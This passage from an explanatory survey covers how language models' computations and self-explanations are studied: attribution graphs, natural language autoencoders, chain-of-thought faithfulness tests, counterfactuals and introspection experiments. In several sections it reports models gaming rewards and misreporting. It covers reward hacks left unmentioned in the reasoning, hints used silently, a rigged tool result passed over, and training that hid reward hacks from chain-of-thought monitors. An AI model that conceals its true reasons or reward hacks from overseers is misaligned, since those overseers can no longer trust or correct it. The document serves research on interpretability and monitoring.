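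The replacement only roughly copies the original model. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the replacement goes wrong, so that its output matches the original's exactly. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but their size shows how much of the computation the features miss.

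A graph starts from one prompt and one output token. The software calculates every direct effect of an earlier feature s on a later feature t:

effect = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

If a "Dallas" feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these effects, so the software keeps only the ones that matter most to the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and corrections, and what remains explains a fifth less of the behaviour. Hundreds of features and corrections are often left, with tens of thousands of effects between them. The researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand, because no automatic method of grouping worked well enough.

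Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

The largest omission is attention. The graph takes as given which tokens the model attended to and does not explain why. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small", one crucial step seemed to work by changing what the model attended to, so their graph could not show it.

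### Causal interventions

Because an attribution graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing activations in the original as it runs. They could ablate a feature by setting it to zero, but Ameisen and colleagues usually make a larger change and set it to the negative of its original value.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Claude named other states' capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain that answer, so this is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

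Researchers can only use an intervention to test a mechanism that somebody has thought of. The intervention may also push the model into states that never occur naturally. For example, to make Claude give a synonym of "small" instead of an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their activation in an ordinary request for a synonym. Some of the internal changes in these experiments follow automatically from how the software holds activations fixed, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

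### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Ameisen and their colleagues used these methods to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". To label the features, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. For instance, a feature that is active whenever the second number ends in 9 appears as evenly spaced stripes.

The graph contains parallel paths:

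- **Approximate size.** Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This leads to a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for that particular pair of endings. This leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The two paths combine to produce 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a path of intermediate precision. The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1.

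The interventions support this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the last-digit features for either number, the rest of the last-digit path weakened but the approximate path stayed mostly intact. When they suppressed the approximate features, the reverse happened. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" made Claude answer 98, as if it had kept the approximate sum but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12. It gave 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiments support the separation of the paths better than they support any detailed account of how the paths combine.

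Then the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Claude's explanation is a correct justification, but it describes the method taught in schools rather than the one in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic separately, as training adjusted its weights to give correct answers.

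The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, it helped Claude predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, since the year before the journal began ends in 9. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the graph had features for 4 + 5 that feed into the rest of the calculation. So researchers can sometimes supply the kind of label missing from Saba's imaginary network, where some activation might stand for 7.

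Attribution graphs cannot reliably explain a neural network's computation. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Natural language autoencoders

As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges, the results of these tools are complex and need interpreting. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to get plain English directly:

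1. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives the activations from one layer at one token. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. A reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the model's earlier layers, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
3. Training adjusts both modules to make the rebuilt activations closer to the originals.

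The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activations).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Before training, the verbaliser produced nonsense because it had never received activations as input, so the researchers first trained both modules on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each token. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

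The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The descriptions helped researchers debug an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

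In another test, an AI auditor had to find out why a deliberately misaligned version of Haiku behaved oddly. It could do this without seeing the training data when it used natural language autoencoders, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

But a description can be false even if it allows good reconstruction. Training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whatever it means to a person, so the two modules could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of a code.

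A false statement can also help reconstruction. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage never mentioned, but the name still pointed the reconstructor towards Korean history. Other false statements may persist because the reconstructor can ignore them. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. The verbaliser's rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes, and claims that recurred at several tokens, were more often true.

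Researchers can check the verbaliser's claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was computing this way, and those are the ones that matter for explanation. Because the verbaliser is a capable language model, it might infer something plausible that the activations don't contain. Even an accurate description of the activations may include information that the model never used.

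So the descriptions need testing like any other hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues found that before Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had features for a possible last word, "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found "rabbit" in the descriptions for Opus 4.6 at the same point. They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

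The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the reported answer, so the researchers did not conclude that the model had planned to deceive.

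### Are networks already legible?

These methods all assume that neurons are too tangled to read directly. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption was largely mistaken. Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, had started the project that produced the discouraging GPT-2 figure.

Much of the case for superposition came from an early image network with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape they share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The essay argues that most neurons that seem to detect several things first detected one thing and built on it to detect others. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

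Each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B has two "poles", because its activation can be positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of these poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers can ignore it.

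*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact evidence from a related model, where removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations studied raised prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Using descriptions of neurons written by AI agents, another model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random, which made this test easier than one using passages that almost match the description. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

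A neuron may also look more coherent if researchers study what it adds to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the evangelist. In both cases it promotes the word "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

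Critics doubt that readable neurons would make a whole network readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test of removing weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed was about 20 times higher, and anyone trying to follow the computation has to deal with that number. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, 320 neurons per layer remained for each token, or 32,000 per layer for a passage of 100 tokens.

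testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the question of which prompts the Goodfire results cover. This matters because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the top models. Barez and colleagues, whose review covers the whole field, say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the failures that testing a model's behaviour would miss.

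Recent evidence suggests that neurons are easier to label than most researchers believed in 2023. It provides much less information about whether anyone can combine the labels into an account of a long computation, which requires explaining what the neurons do together as well as what each one represents.

### From the record to human terms

These methods come closer to providing the record than to providing any of the other three things a self-explaining system needs. The activations and weights determine the output, and interventions can show which parts of them mattered.

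Deriving an explanation from that record is much harder than filling in MYCIN's templates. A language model may have millions of features, and after training, people or other models have to guess what each one means. The graphs also leave out the reasons behind the steps. For example, they show that Claude combines an approximate sum with a last digit, but not why training produced that method. Finally, someone has to translate labels such as "add something near 57" into terms that suit the user.

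Suppose researchers applied these methods to the bank's network, which refused an applicant mainly because of her postcode. They might find features that respond to certain postcodes, suppress them, and see the refusal become an approval. The bank could then give her the true reason, which the letter-writing program missed. Postcodes are easy to recognise, but if the refusal depended on a direction that matched no human concept, the researchers could prove that the direction caused the refusal without being able to name what it represented.

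## The reasons language models give for their answers

If the bank's network were a language model, the bank could ask it why it refused the applicant. The model would answer in fluent English and might even mention her postcode. Such a self-explanation is easy to get and to read, but it needs checking as much as any other explanation.

### Where the words come from

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model writes its explanations the same way as its answers. When somebody asks why it rejected an applicant, its input is the conversation so far, including the rejection, and it continues with the kind of text that usually follows such a question.

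A language model explains a loan refusal by continuing the text, which doesn't require it to describe what determined the refusal. The model learns from human writing how loan officers justify refusals. In later training, people often rate its replies, but they can't see its rationale, so they can only reward explanations that seem plausible to them. For example, Claude plausibly said that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but researchers found that it had used a different computation.

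The model's earlier activations can still affect what it writes, so it could in principle report its reasons accurately. The next section covers whether models can do this in practice.

### Reasons written before the answer

A reason the model gives after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes first, can influence the answer because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and feeds it back in. For example, a model adding 264 and 964 might write 264 + 900 = 1164 and then 1164 + 64 = 1228. The model may have used the written 1164 to reach 1228.

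Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as a way to see how the model works. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that, in a sample of 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, 244 regarded them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did. They argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

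Researchers have tested for two ways a chain of thought can fall short as an explanation. The model might have given the same answer without it, or the text might leave out something that affected the answer.

### Planted biases

Researchers usually don't know a language model's full rationale, but they can supply part of it themselves. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biases to their prompts, such as worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these biases systematically changed the models' answers, although the chains of thought never mentioned them. The models gave other reasons for the answers the biases favoured.

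*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum essay, explains that these results rule out the simplest picture, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. Turpin and colleagues compared similar cases that differed in the bias, and the answers changed without any corresponding difference in the stated reasons. Something those reasons did not mention must have affected the answers.

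### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether the answer depends on the text at all. They collected chains of thought from a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and then interfered with the text in four ways:

- **Cutting.** They stopped the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away.
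- **Adding a mistake.** They replaced one sentence with a faulty version and let the model continue from there.
- **Filler.** They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to find out whether the model just needed more tokens in which to compute.
- **Paraphrase.** They had a model reword the reasoning, in case the original wording carried hidden information.

In one example, the model's answer clearly depended on its written reasoning. The researchers asked what share of a population own at least four televisions if 30 per cent own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed the 24 in its reasoning to 20, it calculated 6 per cent, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead.

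The model's answers depended on its chain of thought much more in some tasks than in others. On algebra word problems, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time and raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent. On school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time, and the model got 96 per cent of the easier questions right with or without it.

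Filler text did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected it. This is evidence against hidden computation and hidden codes in that model. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the larger model did, probably because the larger model more often had the answer already.

These tests measure how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, which is only part of faithfulness. A model may describe its rationale correctly even if it doesn't need the chain of thought to reach its answer. It may also rely on the text but leave out a planted bias that influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model reasoned.

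### Hints in reasoning models

Since then, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write much longer chains of thought. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, six kinds of hint that pointed to a particular answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. According to Young, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

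The Anthropic researchers also tried further training that rewarded correct outcomes. This made the models acknowledge hints somewhat more often, but the improvement levelled off. In another experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for unearned rewards, a behaviour known as reward hacking. The models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Each model answered each question without a hint and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 cases where the model switched to that wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size hardly predicted its rate.

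The rates also depended on the kind of hint and the judging method. Young's other method first searched the text for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
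| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79% | 88% |

The professor hint has the highest rate by the word search and one of the lowest by Claude's judgment, probably because the word search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me check" and then finds its own arguments for B would pass the word search but could fail Claude's stricter test.

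In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75 per cent of the hints that changed its answers, nearly twice the rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. No single figure can therefore serve as a model's faithfulness rate, although both studies found that DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

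Users may see even less than these figures suggest. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their final answers. But the prompt told them to select exactly one option, so some answers may have been too short to include reasons.

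### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short text has to leave out most of a network's computation, and it may leave out the hint too. When they ran such tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought failed, but some of those passed other tests. For one model, replacing the text with an ellipsis changed the answer in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the cases that had failed with the professor hint.

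Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence a model's answer through its chain of thought without being mentioned there. For example, a model told that a professor favours B might fill its chain of thought with evidence for B and then choose B because of that evidence. The chain of thought would be part of the rationale, but a reader would not learn why the evidence was one-sided.

Their other argument is less convincing. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. If n samples followed the hint and c of those mentioned it, this chance is

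1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 0.9 for 16 samples. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since a model that never mentions the hint would stay at zero. But any model that mentions it occasionally will score higher with more attempts. If each sample independently had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would be enough to reach 0.9. With hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

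Whether an explanation is incomplete or unfaithful also matters less to the person who receives it. If the bank's model refused an applicant mainly because of her postcode, an explanation that mentions only her debts will mislead her much as a false one would, even if her debts were a lesser reason for the refusal.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

A model can also state a counterfactual, such as "I would have approved you if your debts had been £14,000." The bank can easily test this by submitting the altered application in a new conversation and checking whether the model approves it.

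Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked a model to rewrite a school mathematics problem about the weight of a parcel so that the answer would be 25 pounds. In the model's version, the parcel starts at 3 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and then doubles, which makes 22 pounds instead of 25. The researchers also found that the result of such a test can change a lot if the original answer is still in the conversation, so it matters whether the test is run in a new one.

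*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured how good such counterfactuals are, using cases with only two to four features. One task was to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers ran seven models on every possible combination of feature values, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

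When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that reversed their prediction but changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always reversed its prediction, but on average it overshot the smallest sufficient change by 16 to 50 per cent of the range of the data, depending on the task. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time, which doesn't show how large the house needed to be.

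When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, so an applicant who followed such advice exactly would often be refused again. On a task about people's incomes, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent. No model found the smallest sufficient change more than 32 per cent of the time on any task. Random variation does not explain the failures, since 91 per cent of one model's unsuccessful counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task.

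Results on ordinary text are more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to reverse the models' own classifications. Success rates rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between success and general ability, but they tested no very small models, and their task was harder because they knew exactly where each model's answer changed. A model could also succeed at editing reviews without any special knowledge of itself, since replacing "terrible" with "great" would reverse almost any model's classification.

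Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the model to identify the key reasons for its classification before it edited the text. The edits became smaller and fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, which made the explanations more plausible. But the edits reversed the classification less often, which made the explanations less faithful.

### When the model needs the text

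Most of the hints in these experiments were very simple. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news report on Anthropic's study, points out that a model could repeat the hinted answer without any reasoning. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that when a hint stated the answer plainly, models often used it without mentioning it, but they were more likely to mention a hint written as an equation.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built a test around this difference. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the chain of thought as a tool that a model uses for hard tasks, rather than a full account of its reasoning. If the model can't do something without a chain of thought, the text should contain signs of it.

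METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, plus a clue to the answer. If a model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser. METR also measured whether each model could work out a clue without writing anything. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the model could not work out this way, the researchers found only three in which it plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked the clue out.

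This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful under the relaxed definition because the response includes all the major steps, even though the model made up the dream. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

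For monitoring, the relaxed sense may be enough. METR gave a second model the problem and the first model's chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked it whether the first model had used a clue. The second model detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2 per cent of the runs that did not. It did almost as well on clues that were easy enough to use without written reasoning.

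METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them. That prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often, although attempts to make them hide their reasoning did not change the main results. The monitor was also told what to look for. An applicant reading the model's reasoning would not have that guidance and would probably believe the dream.

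### Training can change what the text contains

Training also affects how informative a chain of thought is. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, in which the training process had access to the model's thoughts and could score them. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the text rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without access to the thoughts, the mentions stayed roughly constant. The experiment was small and was not part of any released model, but it suggests that penalising bad reasoning can remove evidence of bad behaviour without stopping it.

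Training can also make the chain of thought more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages models to include as much information as possible about the output that follows. The method made models' behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning, even when earlier training had made that reasoning less informative. But a chain of thought that helps a reader predict an output does not necessarily describe what caused it.

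### Reasoning without text

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models improve, they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Some researchers are also developing latent reasoning, which *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes as reasoning whose steps are internal states that never become words.

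This weakens the case for treating reasoning text as an explanation. METR's most reassuring result applies to tasks that a model can't do without the text, and better models will have fewer such tasks. On other tasks, a chain of thought is more like a reason given afterwards. It may be accurate, but coming before the answer doesn't show that the answer depended on it. If the bank's model can assess an application without writing anything, the bank has to test whether the stated reasons affected the refusal, for instance by changing the applicant's postcode and running the model again.

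## Whether a model can observe and report its own workings

The bank's model might have an advantage over outsiders in explaining the refusal, because the activations that produced the refusal can affect what the model writes afterwards. Researchers call this advantage privileged access. Without it, the model is only guessing, and anyone who has read the application and knows how banks behave could also guess that the applicant's debts were too high. If the model explains the refusal no better than that person, asking it reveals nothing about its workings.

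In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people, too, often explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

### Models that predict themselves

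In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict properties of their own responses, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a sceptical review with new experiments, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that these models predicted their own responses better than other models with equally good information about them did.

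However, a model can do this by self-simulation, working out its response internally and then using that response to answer the question about it. This gives the model privileged access to what it would answer, but not to why it would answer that way. Similarly, a person asked whether their answer to 17 × 6 would be even can calculate 102 and say yes without any insight into how they multiply.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues asked about the reasons for a model's choices, in a study that Singh and colleagues consider the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products, such as two refrigerators, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each product had five numerical attributes, and each person had five random weights that determined how much those attributes counted. The models trained on 5,000 choices made with these weights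 but never saw the weights.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models could not have worked out the answers from common sense, since they scored 0.10 and −0.01 before training. Further training on examples of accurate self-reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of product that those examples did not cover.

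These weights apply to many choices, so reporting them is closer to a global explanation than to an account of one decision. Training might also have stored a fact about the preferences along with the preferences, and the model could retrieve that fact without observing how it chooses.

Siyuan Song and colleagues argue that beating one other model is too low a standard. They define introspection as producing self-reports that are more reliable than anything an outsider could learn with equal or less computation. They asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly software picks each token. Some answers looked like introspection, but a second model could judge the temperature just as well by reading the same text. In a separate study of 21 open models, they found no evidence that a model's answers to questions about language matched its own internal probabilities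 better than they matched a very similar model's.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences about everyday actions into two groups according to a model's activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the group of a new sentence, which seemed to show that it could observe its own activations. But simple classifiers did at least as well using only the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them, so the model could have sorted the sentences by their content. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, so that content no longer helped, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common group.

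### Concept injection

To rule out guessing from the input, a researcher can change the activations and leave the text alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models, using a method called concept injection:

1. Lindsey recorded the model's activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control prompt. The difference is a pattern that stands for "all caps".
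2. A new prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one.
3. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations of one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its reply. On others, nothing was added.

When the all-caps pattern was injected into Claude Opus 4.1, the model replied that it noticed an injected thought, which seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported this immediately, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own reply. At the best layer and strength for the injection, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one.

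The experiment can confirm only that the model detected an injection and named the right concept. Lindsey does not treat the rest of these replies as reliable. For example, Opus 4.1 also described the all-caps thought as "overly intense", which it may have made up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain its output. When Lindsey placed an irrelevant word, "bread", in the model's reply and asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted it as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. This is evidence that a model's claims about its intentions can have an internal basis, though here that basis led the model to accept as its own a word that Lindsey had inserted.

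Explaining a loan refusal is also much harder than detecting a strong foreign pattern one time in five. The bank's model would have to identify which of its many ordinary activations led to the refusal, without anyone telling it to look for something unusual.

### What the models detect

In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a model could answer correctly by detecting that something is odd, without detecting that its activations had changed. Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities with a third kind of trial. They injected nothing, but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

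When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could report only an injection or nothing, they detected many real injections and rarely gave false alarms on ordinary trials, as Claude had. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. Singh and colleagues then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey had used, because only Anthropic has access to it.

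This result doesn't rule out introspection in the models. Someone with a tune in their head may not know where it came from, and Singh and colleagues accept that a system could likewise monitor its states without detecting their source. They conclude that the original experiment doesn't show what the models were detecting.

Singh and colleagues also set a stricter condition for introspection. It requires second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. A network could have a simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever its activations are unusually large. The rule might be very accurate without the network representing those activations as its own states. Singh and colleagues have no direct test for this condition, and Lindsey also acknowledges not having demonstrated such a representation. For someone who wants an explanation,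 the condition matters less than whether the report is true and depends on the real cause.

Smaller models may not even detect changes to their own activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether their computation had changed. The chance that a model would give a higher detection rating to an altered run than to an unaltered one was 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

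The activations of two of the models did contain the information, though, since a simple classifier reading them detected the alterations with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs in a test with patterns absent from its training. Another model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but reported less confidence in it when its activations had changed. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs in putting the internal state into words.

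*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anyone had injected concepts into its earlier context, but its middle layers contained signs of detection that weakened towards the output. Giving it accurate information about how introspection works in AI models raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

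Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept, and often guess a common word. Kulveit's model did somewhat better. With the extra instructions, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts Kulveit had injected, up from 0.61 without them. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

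Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reviews a year of these experiments, repeats them on many models and calls the results "fairly messy". Shiller finds that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. Only the leading companies can examine the most plausible candidates for real introspection, so Shiller puts the burden on researchers there to show that their models are different.

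### Training a model to describe its activations

Since a trained model could report what Ferrara's untrained ones could not, developers might be able to teach self-explanation. The difficulty is finding correct answers to train on, since human raters can't supply them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took the answers from existing interpretability methods and experiments. They trained models on three kinds of question:

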